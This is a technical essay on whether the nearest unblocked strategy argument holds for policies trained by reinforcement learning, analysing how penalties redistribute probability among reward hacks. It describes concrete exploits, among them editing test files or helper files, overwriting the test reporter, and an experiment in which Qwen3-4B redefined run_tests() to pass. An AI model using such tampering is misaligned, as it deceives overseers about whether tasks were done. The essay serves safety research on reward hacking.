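# Does the nearest unblocked strategy argument apply to policies trained by gradient descent?

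## The argument, and how a trained policy differs from a planner

In AI safety, the nearest unblocked strategy is the permitted option that most resembles a forbidden one and serves the same end without falling under the wording of the ban. The phrase also names an argument about patching. If designers see an AI system do something harmful and forbid only that behavior, the system will probably switch to the closest behavior they forgot to forbid, and a second ban will only lead to a third. People usually make this argument about a planner, a system that compares possible actions by their predicted results and takes the best one.

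The AI agents in use in 2026 are large neural networks that first learn to predict text and then go through reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and a training algorithm makes the well-graded behaviour more common. Unlike a planner, this procedure doesn't have to compare all the options, and it never grades behaviour that doesn't occur in training. So it isn't obvious that an argument about planners applies to these agents.

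The answer affects a good deal of practical work. During training, networks often learn an exploit, which is behaviour that earns the reward without doing the intended task. This is called reward hacking. The easy remedy is to penalize or block the exploit that the designers know about (the listed exploit). The argument predicts that a substitute, meaning another exploit that still earns reward after the patch, will replace it.

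### An AI told to produce happiness

The standard statement of the argument is *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the now-closed online encyclopedia Arbital. Suppose a decision rule ranks option X highest, and the designers add a penalty P that they think covers everything wrong with X. The next-best option may then be X′, the option most like X that doesn't trigger P.

The entry's example is an AI whose utility function, the score it maximizes, measures human happiness. At first the AI sorts files, tells jokes and takes out the garbage for landladies, so the programmers give it more computing power. It can now consider more options, and giving people heroin scores best. The programmers catch the plan in time and add a penalty of 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin. A slightly smarter version switches to cocaine. After the programmers work through the schedule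 of prohibited drugs, the next version proposes research into a new drug that no schedule lists. They then penalize the AI for forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, so it plans to build a separate machine to do the forcing. When they rule out machines, it plans to pay people to do it, and when they rule that out, it plans an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After they ban persuasion, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well until it is too capable for anyone to edit. It then finds a way to alter human brains so that they flood themselves with their own opiates.

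In the example, the patches fail even though the programmers can see each plan before the AI carries it out, and the AI neither hides its plans nor resists correction until the very end. The AI turns to paying people to administer the drug as soon as it recalculates its best option under the new penalty. It considers the brain alteration only later, once it is capable enough to find that option. A patched system can therefore behave well for a long time while a harmful strategy remains unblocked, so its good behaviour is weak evidence that the patches are complete.

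An AI maximizes a utility function U₁ and arrives at an option X₁ that the programmers dislike. They add a penalty P₁ to get a new function U₂, and the AI's behaviour becomes acceptable. When its set of options next expands, the best option under U₂ is some X₂ that differs from X₁ by about the minimum needed to get around P₁. X₂ should be close to X₁ because options that share most of the features that made X₁ score well will also get most of its score. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Armstrong starts from the same reasoning and proposes that the system should learn the general rule behind a series of patches.

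### What the argument assumes

Arbital attaches three preconditions to the argument. One is that the search takes place in a rich domain, where the neighbours of X are too many and too complicated for the designers to describe them all. Arbital's entry *rich domain* defines richness relative to human intelligence. In a rich domain, people can't search the space for all its best strategies, and they can't easily prove from the known rules that some outcome is out of reach. Tic-tac-toe on paper is not rich. If a program is penalised for playing in the centre, anyone can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them is strategically almost equivalent to the centre. Chess in an actual room is rich, and Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some of the ways to win that a rulebook leaves out, such as bribing the referees, drugging the opponent or switching the pieces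 while the opponent looks away.

The argument also assumes that the designers lack a complete specification of what they value in the domain. Programmers don't have to keep patching a chess program against bad moves, because they can state exactly which final positions count as a win, but nobody can specify human happiness that exactly.

Both of these conditions concern the task and the designers' knowledge of it, so whether they hold does not depend on how the system came to behave as it does. An agent that works on a real computer with real files is in a rich domain whether it is a planner or was trained by reinforcement learning. The difficulty in applying the argument to trained policies comes from the remaining precondition, which is about the system itself.

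That precondition is that the AI is a consequentialist, meaning that it selects actions for their consequences, or "is conducting some other search" that, when blocked at X, may find a similar X′ that meets the criterion which first promoted X. The second alternative matters here because it leaves open whether a planner is needed and doesn't specify where the search takes place or what carries it out.

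One of Arbital's own examples shows how little planning the pattern might need. An early chess program, poor at pursuing its goal, keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid that move, the program may well move the queen to the left edge for the same reason. Neither move helps it win. The ban stops one symptom without removing the cause, which could happen in a system with no foresight.

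The comments under the entry contain an early version of the dispute about scope. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted that anyone would ever build a system to maximize one thing and rule out the bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, since such a design looked doomed from the start. The entry's author replied that the real disagreement might be whether advanced agents will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space", and promised to note in the text that the problem emerges from "consequentialism and/or bounded maximizing on a rich domain". Bounded maximizing is a fair description of reinforcement learning, which imperfectly raises the average reward over an enormous space of possible networks. But it does so in an unusual way, which has to be understood before anyone can say whether the argument applies.

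### How reinforcement learning trains a policy

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. In a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the rule is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Because each action is sampled from these probabilities, the same prompt can produce different answers. A rollout is one sampled attempt at a task during training, such as a single answer to a maths question or an hour of commands typed into a computer.

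Each rollout receives a numerical reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes training on verifiable rewards, such as whether the model gave the correct answer or whether its code passed all the tests, as the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a deterministic function does the checking, so no human has to grade anything. The check is a proxy reward, the score used in training, and it may differ from the true reward, the score that would measure whether the intended task was done. The two nearly coincide for a sum with one right answer, and that task resembles chess. But they can differ widely for software, because a program can pass its tests without doing what its user needs, so software meets the precondition about incomplete specification.

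*RLVP* (2026), which sets out rules for penalizing agents in training, recommends subtracting from the reward for specific bad actions that a machine can check, such as executing a destructive command or making a call before its precondition holds. This is close to the design Christiano thought nobody would build. His comment may still be right as a forecast of how people will align very advanced systems, but designers of ordinary agents do combine a reward for the outcome with penalties for specific bad actions.

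The training algorithm then changes the weights. In the methods that matter here it follows a policy gradient, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, reduces to one line:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. Ψ measures how good the action turned out to be. The update makes the action more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if Ψ is negative.

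In practice Ψ is usually the reward minus a baseline, often the average reward of other rollouts on the same prompt. A rollout that earned 0.5 becomes more likely if the others averaged 0.2 and less likely if they averaged 0.8. With this baseline, penalizing one behaviour also raises Ψ for the others sampled alongside it, because it lowers the average they are compared with.

Before reinforcement learning, a model is pretrained to predict a vast body of text and usually fine-tuned on examples of good answers. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* distinguishes a further stage between these two, midtraining, and uses a simple simulated learner to study how the starting point affects what reinforcement learning does. The model's probabilities over behaviour at the start of reinforcement learning are its pretrained prior. Developers can keep the policy close to that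 prior with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Lambert reports that this penalty has become less common with the move to verifiable rewards, and that many training setups for reasoning models switch it off entirely.

### Options that nobody has tried

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 when a test suite passes. It has been editing the tests, so the designers now penalize edits to the test files. Another exploit is to overwrite the program that reports the results. A planner with a decent model of the computer can predict that this will produce a pass, so it ranks that option first and takes it on the next attempt, without having done it before.

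A policy gradient includes no such step. The reward for overwriting the reporter has no effect on the weights until a rollout contains that behaviour. Suppose the behaviour's base rate, meaning its probability before training has rewarded it, is one in a million. A run of ten thousand rollouts then has about a 99 per cent chance of containing no instance, in which case training never rewards the exploit. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the same run would contain about ten instances, each with full reward, and the update would start to favour them. *RLVP* warns designers that a credit for compliance "can only reinforce behavior that the policy actually samples", and the same limit applies to rewards for exploits.

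Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, put this in a general form. They treat a training step as multiplying the probability of each output the model already gives by some factor. The average level of any trait, such as flattery or test-editing, then changes by the covariance between that factor and the trait, so it rises if the outputs that gained probability tend to show the trait. To see the dynamics without sampling noise, they trained a policy that was a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions for each. Traits that correlated with reward spread even though the reward function did not depend on them. A trait that no prompt-action pair displayed could not change.

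The table is simpler than a language model in two respects. First, a language model gives nearly every string of text some tiny probability, so the barrier is almost always that a rare behaviour may not appear in a finite number of rollouts, rather than that its probability is zero. Second, the entries in a table are separate, whereas a network produces all its answers from the same weights. An update that makes one answer more likely can also make similar answers more likely, including some that no rollout contained, and a penalty can make similar answers less likely. A policy gradient gets its reward signal only from sampled behaviour, but the update's effect on other behaviour depends on the network.

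In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) draws a stronger conclusion from the same mechanism. Turner argues that reward reshapes a network, but that there is no general reason for reward to become the network's goal. Some algorithms provably reach the best possible policy. Value iteration, for example, keeps a value estimate for every state and passes the value of a distant reward back from state to state until it reaches the present one, so a large enough reward on another continent eventually leads the agent to travel there. Turner objects that real agents don't meet the conditions of such proofs. An agent that tried every action at least once "would quickly kill itself", so real agents will not explore that way and will leave some rewards uncollected.

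Whether trained networks come to care about reward is contested, but the present question doesn't depend on the answer. The useful part of Turner's case is the narrower claim that a reward that no rollout collects cannot pull the policy toward it. Turner also says that starting reinforcement learning from a pretrained language model changes the picture, but the essay does not analyse how. That gap has since become important because nearly all of today's agents start from such a model. Its training text describes thousands of ways to cheat, so it doesn't have to discover cheating by accident, as a network trained from scratch would.

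### Search by training and search by the policy

"Some other search" can mean the search that trains a network or a search that the trained network runs itself. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A learning algorithm fits this definition because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights, and a planning algorithm fits because it searches through plans. A trained network may or may not fit. Hubinger and colleagues use the comparison of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching for a way to do so, because its designer already did the searching. Many trained networks are like that, including ordinary image classifiers.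 But a network can also learn to run its own search, predicting where various plans would lead and picking among them. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and a network that runs its own search a mesa-optimizer.

A pair of levers shows the difference. Train a simple network with no memory to pull whichever lever pays, and it learns to pull the left one. Swap the payoffs after training has ended and it goes on pulling left indefinitely, because only more training could change it. Now train a network that receives a record of its recent rewards, and swap the payoffs often during training. With its weights frozen, this second network can pull left a few times, collect nothing, and change to the right. The same kind of training algorithm produced both, yet a blocked option stops the first and merely redirects the second. (The second network need not be planning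 in any rich sense. It has learned a rule for responding to failure, and that is enough to carry it to the other lever.)

The nearest unblocked strategy argument could apply to search done by training or by the trained policy, and it would look different in each case. When training does the searching, the designers put the penalty into the reward, and over many updates the policy may drift to a substitute even though no single rollout involved comparing the alternatives. Training does search a rich space. Evolved programs and Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program that devised strategies for a naval wargame, are older examples of search that continued after someone blocked its best solution. But training searches locally, starting from the current policy and moving according to what that policy happens to produce, so "nearest" means something like "easiest to reach from here". The policy may almost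 never sample the alternative that a human would call most similar in its effects.

When the policy itself searches for strategies, the original argument applies with few changes. The ban can be imposed long after training, as an instruction or a software filter, and the policy can find a substitute on its next attempt, even if no rollout contained it.

Most of the debate over which behaviours reinforcement learning spreads has gone on in words. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on 3 December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes qualitative arguments as dominating the discussion and offers a formal framework for measuring the pressures involved. For the nearest unblocked strategy argument, the matter comes down to four questions:

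1. Where does the probability go? A policy's probabilities add up to one, so whatever a penalty takes from the listed exploit must end up on other behaviour. That could be honest work or a substitute. It could also be nothing useful: *RLVP* describes an "inaction trap", in which the penalty becomes the main learning signal and the agent avoids it by doing very little.
2. Does training sample the substitute? This depends on the substitute's base rate, on how much the policy explores, and on what pretraining has already made likely.
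3. Does the penalty cover the substitute? The designers may have worded it broadly enough to catch the neighbour directly. Failing that, the shared weights may carry the lesson from one exploit to the next, or may not.
4. Does the policy itself plan? If it does, it can arrive at a substitute that training never sampled and never penalized, and a low base rate during training offers much less protection.

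## Where probability goes when a trained behaviour is penalized

Take again the agent that gets a reward of 1 when a test suite passes, and suppose its designers find out late that it cheats. It now edits the test files in 90 per cent of its attempts. In another 1 per cent it leaves those files alone and edits a helper file that they load, which is a close variant of the same exploit. About once in a million attempts it overwrites the program that reports the results, a more remote exploit. In the remaining 9 per cent or so it tries to write working code and succeeds half the time, so honest successes and honest failures each make up about 4.5 per cent of all attempts. The designers then change the scoring so that a pass earns nothing if the agent edited the test files. These invented numbers are enough to work out where the 90 per cent goes.

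### The softmax update

A policy network doesn't output probabilities directly. For each option i it outputs a score z_i, the option's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

All the options share one denominator, so raising one logit lowers every other probability. Specifically, a small rise in z_i raises p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers each other p_j at the rate p_i p_j. The average reward is r̄ = Σ_j p_j r_j. Multiplying each change in probability by that option's reward and adding up gives the effect of z_i on the average:

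∂r̄/∂z_i = p_i r_i − p_i Σ_j p_j r_j = p_i (r_i − r̄)

A policy gradient pushes each logit in proportion to this quantity. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the same form for tasks with many steps, with the action's advantage over the policy's average in place of r_i − r̄. The size of the push depends on both the option's current probability and how its reward compares with the average, so a high-reward option that the policy almost never takes gets almost no push.

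Before the patch, the agent's average reward is about 0.955, and the push on the variant is 0.01 × 0.045, or 0.00045. When the listed exploit stops earning reward, the average drops to 0.055 and the push on the variant rises to 0.01 × 0.945, or 0.00945. This is 21 times as large, although the variant's own reward hasn't changed. The push on honest success also grows 21-fold, to about 0.043. The push on the remote exploit grows by the same factor, but it is still 45,000 times smaller than the push on honest success because the remote exploit is 45,000 times less likely.

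A harsher patch changes the early part of this. If editing the tests earns −1 instead of 0, the average reward falls to −0.845, which puts honest failure, with a reward of 0, well above average. Honest failure gets a push of 0.038, compared with 0.083 for honest success. For a while, the update favours everything except the listed exploit, including failure. This is one way a policy can fall into the inaction trap that *RLVP* describes. As the listed exploit becomes rare, the average rises back above zero and the probability of honest failure starts to fall again.

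A real agent chooses among tokens (words or fragments of words), and editing a test file takes a long sequence of them, so treating a whole strategy as one option is a simplification. It works well for a small language model that Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) describe in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They fine-tuned the model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answers correctly when the question is labelled A and refuses when it is labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. The fine-tuned model picked each character about half the time. They then ran reinforcement learning on questions with label A only. The model came to answer as Alice almost always, and its accuracy on label B fell from 40 per cent to zero, though the questions under the two labels were identical. Training had moved probability between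 two strategies that the model already had. The model was built to have this structure, and ordinary models may not have such distinct strategies.

### Options that the penalty doesn't mention

The formula above averages over everything the policy might sample. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, work out what one penalized sample does. If the policy samples token y and gets a negative reward, the logits move as follows:

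change in z_y ∝ −p_y (1 − p_y)

change in z_v ∝ +p_v p_y, for every other token v

A penalty on one token raises all the others in proportion to their current probability, regardless of their quality.

Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model by penalizing wrong answers, without rewarding correct ones. Its first-try accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 63.2 to 75.7 per cent. The standard algorithm GRPO, which uses both rewards and penalties, reached 76.3. With 256 tries per problem, the penalty-only model solved 96.9 per cent, as many as before training, whereas a model trained only on its correct answers fell to 91.2. Penalizing a wrong answer shifts probability to the model's other plausible answers, and this improved accuracy because those answers were often right. If they had been exploits that the scoring accepted, the penalties would have made those exploits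 more likely.

Raising logits in proportion to probability isn't the same as sharing out the freed probability in proportion. If training simply deleted the penalized option and rescaled the rest, every other option would grow by the same factor. The logit update gives the biggest lift to whatever is already biggest, and a smaller option can lose probability even while its logit rises. Working through the softmax for a small step, an unpenalized option v gains probability only if

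p_v + p_y > Σ_k p_k²

where the sum runs over all the options. The right-hand side measures how concentrated the policy is, and for the cheating agent it is about 0.81. Penalize the listed exploit, and the left-hand side is at least 0.90 for every other option, so they all gain and the distribution flattens. Now suppose the designers haven't noticed the listed exploit and penalize the variant instead. The listed exploit gains, since 0.90 + 0.01 is more than 0.81. Honest success, at 0.045 + 0.01, loses.

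Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the squeezing effect. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, trace it to the shared denominator. A token with negligible probability can hardly become less likely, so penalizing it mostly changes the probabilities of other tokens, and the dominant token gains. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, looked for the effect in language models by recording the probabilities of the top-ranked tokens throughout training. GRPO steadily concentrated probability on the first-ranked token. Training on penalties alone also did this, but more slowly, as one would expect if some of the penalties fell on lower-ranked tokens.

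The order in which designers penalize exploits therefore matters. Penalizing a rare exploit before anyone notices a common one can make the common one more likely and honest work less likely. Once honest work is the most probable behaviour, penalties on the remaining exploits make it more likely still. This reasoning depends on the options being separate, but in a network they share weights. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that penalties on wrong answers also hold down the probability of correct answers that resemble them.

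### The closest policy that earns full reward

A single step shows which way the probability starts to move, but not where it ends up. For that there is a theorem by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, who wanted to explain why models lose fewer of their old skills in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, where they imitate fixed example answers. Assume that the reward is binary, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Usually a great many policies earn full reward. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient converges to a particular one of them:

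π† = the policy in P* ∩ Π that minimizes KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the policy at the start of training, P* is the set of policies that always succeed, and Π is the set of policies the network can represent. The KL divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is the sum over outputs y of π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is large when π often produces outputs that π₀ rarely produces.

A policy that always succeeds puts all its probability on S, the set of successful outputs. Its divergence from π₀ equals its divergence from π₀ restricted to S, plus the constant −log π₀(S). If the network can represent any distribution, the minimum is therefore π₀ restricted to S, which gives failed outputs zero probability and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor.

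This is close to a nearest unblocked strategy theorem for trained policies. The patch makes the current policy fail, and training moves it to the nearest policy that succeeds under the new scoring. The theorem doesn't require the policy to plan ahead. But distance here is measured between probability distributions, so a behaviour counts as near if the old policy already produced it fairly often, regardless of how much it resembles the penalized behaviour.

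The conditions are demanding. The main statement assumes that Π is convex. The detailed version in the appendix assumes an exponential family (a class of distributions that includes the softmax over a fixed list of options) and requires that the family contain a policy that always succeeds. The proof treats training as repeating two steps: discard the failed samples, then fit the policy to the rest. The fit has to be exact every time, or close enough that the errors add up to a finite total. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the policies a neural network can represent don't in general form such a family, so training may miss the closest policy. A further difficulty is that a standard language model gives every output some probability, including failures, so it can approach full reward but never reach it (Dymetman 2026, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*).

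Shenfeld and colleagues used a toy task so that they could run training to convergence. They fine-tuned a three-layer network that had already learned to classify images of digits and clothing to report whether a digit is even or odd, counting any digit of the right parity as correct. For an image of a 4, 0 and 8 are both correct answers, so many policies are perfect. Reinforcement learning ended closer to the starting policy than supervised training on arbitrarily chosen correct labels did, and it damaged the clothing classifier less. They also calculated the closest perfect policy exactly and trained a network to imitate it. That network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that reinforcement learning came close to the nearest perfect policy without reaching it. In a 3-billion-parameter language model answering science questions, two reinforcement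 learning methods with no KL penalty again moved the policy less than two methods that learned from fixed data. The experiments support a tendency toward nearby policies, but they don't show that the exact proportions are preserved.

The KL penalty imposes closeness directly, by subtracting β times KL(π ‖ p₀) from the reward, where p₀ is a reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is then

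π*(y) = p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where R(y) is the reward for output y and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, point out what this implies for two correct answers: the exponential factor is the same for both, so they keep the ratio that they had under p₀. Dymetman proves that with a binary reward, as β shrinks toward zero, this optimum approaches p₀ restricted to the successful outputs. If the reference policy is the one that training started from, that is the same policy as in the theorem of Shenfeld and colleagues.

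Dymetman also gives a reason to expect real networks to miss that policy. A network that can't represent it exactly has to give up some success or some closeness, and a small β puts nearly all the weight on success. In a numerical example with five possible outputs, the objective ends up favouring a policy that succeeds 98 per cent of the time but badly distorts the proportions over one that succeeds 93 per cent of the time and nearly keeps them.

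### The patched agent

For the agent that edits its tests, the behaviours that still succeed had a combined probability of 0.055001. The closest fully rewarded policy gives each of them its old probability divided by that number.

| Behaviour | Share when the patch arrives | Closest fully rewarded policy | The same, if honest success is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the test files (listed exploit) | 90% | 0 | 0 |
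| Edit the helper file (variant) | 1% | 18% | 99.99% |
| Overwrite the reporter (remote exploit) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.01% |
| Honest success | 4.5% | 82% | – |
| Honest failure | 4.5% | 0 | 0 |

The patch mostly works here. Cheating falls from 91 per cent of attempts to 18, and most of the freed probability goes to honest work, because that was the most common behaviour that still earned reward. In the last column, the agent can't do the task honestly, and the patch replaces one exploit almost entirely with another, as the nearest unblocked strategy argument predicts.

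Honest work keeps its share only if it can become about as reliable as cheating, so the last column also covers tasks where it can't. The 82 per cent assumes that the agent can learn to produce the honest attempts that succeed without the ones that fail, which is reasonable for a task it can master. If honest effort keeps succeeding only half the time, however long training lasts, then no policy that relies on it always succeeds. The only fully rewarded policies the network can represent are then made up of exploits, and the closest of those gives the variant 99.99 per cent.

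Suppose the remote exploit, overwriting the reporter, earns a reward of 1.01, which is 0.01 more than the other successes, perhaps because it is faster and the scoring includes a small speed bonus. A planner that knows this chooses the remote exploit every time, regardless of the starting probabilities. Under a KL penalty, the extra 0.01 only multiplies the exploit's odds against the other successes by exp(0.01/β). With β at 0.01 that is a factor of 2.7, which raises the exploit's frequency from about one attempt in 55,000 to one in 20,000. β would have to be as low as 0.0009 for the exploit to be as likely as honest success.

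With no KL penalty, the planner and the training algorithm agree in one idealized limit. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that exact gradient ascent, run forever, drives the probability of every option with less than the maximum reward to zero, so the remote exploit would eventually take over. But once most attempts succeed and the average reward is close to 1, the push toward the remote exploit is only about 0.000001 × 0.01, roughly four million times weaker than the push toward honest success just after the patch. In practice, a training run may never sample the remote exploit.

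### When two substitutes pay the same

The variant's 18 per cent depends on the variant and honest success keeping their old ratio, and the basic softmax update doesn't preserve it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the ratio between two options changes over time, writing a_i for r_i − r̄:

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

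If the two options earn the same reward, the right-hand side is their common advantage multiplied by p_i − p_j. As long as that reward is above the average, the more probable option pulls further ahead, because it is sampled more often and so gets more reinforcement, which makes it more probable still. Barzdukas and colleagues prove a matching result for the options with the highest reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same cycle in GRPO, where all the correct answers to a prompt get identical credit and the imbalance comes from sampling.

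In the example, if training follows the plain gradient from the moment of the patch until 99 per cent of attempts succeed, the variant ends up with about 0.3 per cent of the successes instead of 18 per cent, because the feedback amplifies honest success's initial lead of 4.5 to 1. The same feedback favours cheating when cheating starts out more common. If honest success had started at 0.5 per cent, half as common as the variant, the variant would get two thirds of the successes under the fixed-ratio rule and more than 99 per cent under the plain gradient. So patching looks more effective under the plain gradient than under the theorem on tasks where honest success is more common than the best remaining exploit, and less effective on tasks where it isn't.

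Natural-gradient updates do keep the ratio. The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the policy's distribution, whereas the plain gradient measures it by how much the logits change. For a softmax policy, this cancels the factor p_i in the logit update. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the result in closed form: the new policy is the starting policy multiplied by exp(the sum, over all updates, of step size times value) and then normalized. Options of equal value get equal multipliers, so their ratio never changes. With the fixed rewards of the one-step example, the new policy is proportional to p₀(y) exp(tR(y)), where t is the total of the step sizes. This is also the optimum under a KL penalty with β = 1/t, so stopping a natural-gradient run early gives the same policy as optimizing fully with that penalty.

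*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects this update to the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a type's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average. The natural and plain gradient rules are easy to confuse because the expression p_i(r_i − r̄) is the rate of change of the probability under the natural gradient but of the logit under the plain gradient.

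The natural gradient avoids collapse onto one outcome when rewards are equal, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in describing the collapse as independent of the optimization algorithm. It also isn't safe to read *RL's Razor* as a guarantee that training preserves the proportions among successful outcomes. Its proof fits the policy fully to each batch of successes before drawing new samples, and a full fit reproduces the proportions in the batch. Ordinary training takes only a small step before drawing new samples from the slightly changed policy. Each step points in the direction the proof requires, but it also slightly increases the lead of the most probable outcome.

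Real training runs use more elaborate optimizers than either idealization, so experiments are needed to find out which describes them better. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) gave language models problems with several distinct correct solutions, such as colouring a graph, and used a program to identify which solution each answer used. In 14 of 15 comparisons on a 3-billion-parameter model, correct answers were less varied after reinforcement learning than before. The model initially solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way, but after training with a variant of GRPO this fell to as few as 22. These results seem to fit the plain gradient much better than fixed proportions.

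A KL penalty can preserve the proportions, at least in small settings. In a toy problem with two separate groups of rewarded actions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that GRPO kept both groups at every positive strength of KL penalty they tried. But Lambert reports that many training setups for reasoning models omit the penalty. For such models, it is safer to expect that the most probable of the behaviours still rewarded will gain more than its proportional share.

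### Two meanings of "nearest"

For a planner, the nearest unblocked strategy is the allowed option most similar in form to the forbidden one, and so usually close to it in value, though the planner will choose a very different option if that scores slightly higher. In policy gradient training, the nearest strategy is the one that still earns reward and that the current policy is already likely to produce. The variant gained more probability from the patch than the remote exploit did because it started at 1 per cent rather than one in a million, although both pass the tests equally well without working code. In this sense, the nearest alternative to cheating may be honest work, even though the two have nothing in common except that they earn the reward.

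The two meanings coincide when resemblance makes a behaviour probable. Editing a helper file takes nearly the same commands as editing a test file, so an agent that constantly edits test files will sometimes edit a helper file, by chance or because it learned a general habit of changing whatever the tests depend on. The meanings differ when a behaviour has a similar effect but takes unfamiliar steps. Overwriting the reporter has the same effect as editing the tests, but the agent would have to change a part of the system that it almost never touches. The meanings also differ when a common but unrelated behaviour happens to be rewarded, for instance if a program that exits early counts as a pass.

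The timing of the penalty also matters, because training measures distance from the current policy. Suppose that before reinforcement learning the model edited the test files in 1 per cent of attempts, edited the helper file in 0.01 per cent, and succeeded honestly in 30 per cent. If editing the test files earns no reward from the start, the closest fully rewarded policy edits the helper file in one attempt in 3,000. If the designers remove that reward only after the agent has learned to edit the test files, the figure is 18 per cent.

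The extra reward for the listed exploit doesn't explain that difference by itself. If the options were separate entries in a table, the natural gradient would make the listed exploit dominant but keep the variant and honest success at a ratio of 1 to 3,000, and the plain gradient would shift the ratio further toward honest success. The variant can gain probability relative to honest success because, in a network, practice at one kind of tampering can make similar kinds more likely. Honest effort also becomes less likely each time it fails, while the variant earns reward every time. Both effects build up for as long as the exploit goes unnoticed.

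A penalty added late in training also leaves fewer successful attempts to learn from. d'Aliberti and colleagues show that as a solution becomes rare, its chance of appearing in a rollout and its expected contribution to the gradient both approach zero. The algorithms they studied learn nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If the penalty is added when the agent edits its tests 90 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one success. If it is added when the agent does so 99.9 per cent of the time, and all other behaviours have become proportionally rarer, fewer than 1 per cent will. If the penalty is there from the start and 30 per cent of attempts succeed honestly, nearly every group will contain a success.

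A KL penalty can undo some of this if its reference policy is the model from before reinforcement learning. The optimum p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) depends on the reference and the new scoring, not on what the agent has learned since, so with enough training a late patch would produce the same policy as an early one. If the reference is a copy of the agent that already cheats, the penalty preserves the habit. With β at 1, the best policy for the patched agent still edits its tests in 82 per cent of attempts. Without a KL penalty, nothing in the update pulls the agent back toward the policy it had before it learned to cheat. Designers in that position would probably do better to return to a copy saved before the exploit took hold and train again with the patch in place.

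## Whether training ever samples the substitute

In the example of the patched agent, the patch made the agent barely more likely to overwrite the program that reports test results, because it almost never tried this. This suggests a serious objection to extending the nearest unblocked strategy argument to trained policies. An exploit that never appears in a rollout can't replace the patched one, however much reward it would earn. If most substitutes never appear in rollouts, designers who keep patching the exploits they see will eventually have none left to patch.

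How much protection this gives depends on the probability p of the behaviour in each rollout and the number N of rollouts in training. The average number of instances is Np, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table applies these formulas to a run of 51,200 rollouts and to one 100 times as large, assuming that the probabilities don't change during training.

| Base rate | Average instances in 51,200 rollouts | Chance of at least one | Average instances in 5.12 million rollouts |
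|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 512 | nearly 100% | 51,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 99% | 512 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 40% | 51 |
| 1 in a million | 0.05 | 5% | 5 |

An exploit with a base rate of one in a million would be absent from 19 out of 20 runs of the smaller size, but would almost certainly appear in a run of the larger size. So the objection is serious for rare exploits in small runs, but it doesn't apply to an exploit that the policy already shows in one attempt out of a hundred.

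### An exploit that began at 0.09 per cent

The smaller run in the table is a real one from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), which studies how Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learns to cheat at programming puzzles. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the answer. If the answer defines its own function with that name, the new definition replaces the real tests, though the prompt doesn't point this out.

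In the first version of the experiment, from December 2025, the model overrode the tests or tried to in 0.09 per cent of its answers before training. Exploitation rose sharply after 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, the model exploited the flaw in about 79 per cent of its answers to a separate set of test problems. In another 14 per cent, it solved the problem correctly but overrode the tests anyway.

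Each of the 200 training steps used a batch of 256 rollouts, which Wong and colleagues specify as 16 answers to each of 16 prompts. Training therefore sampled 51,200 rollouts in total.

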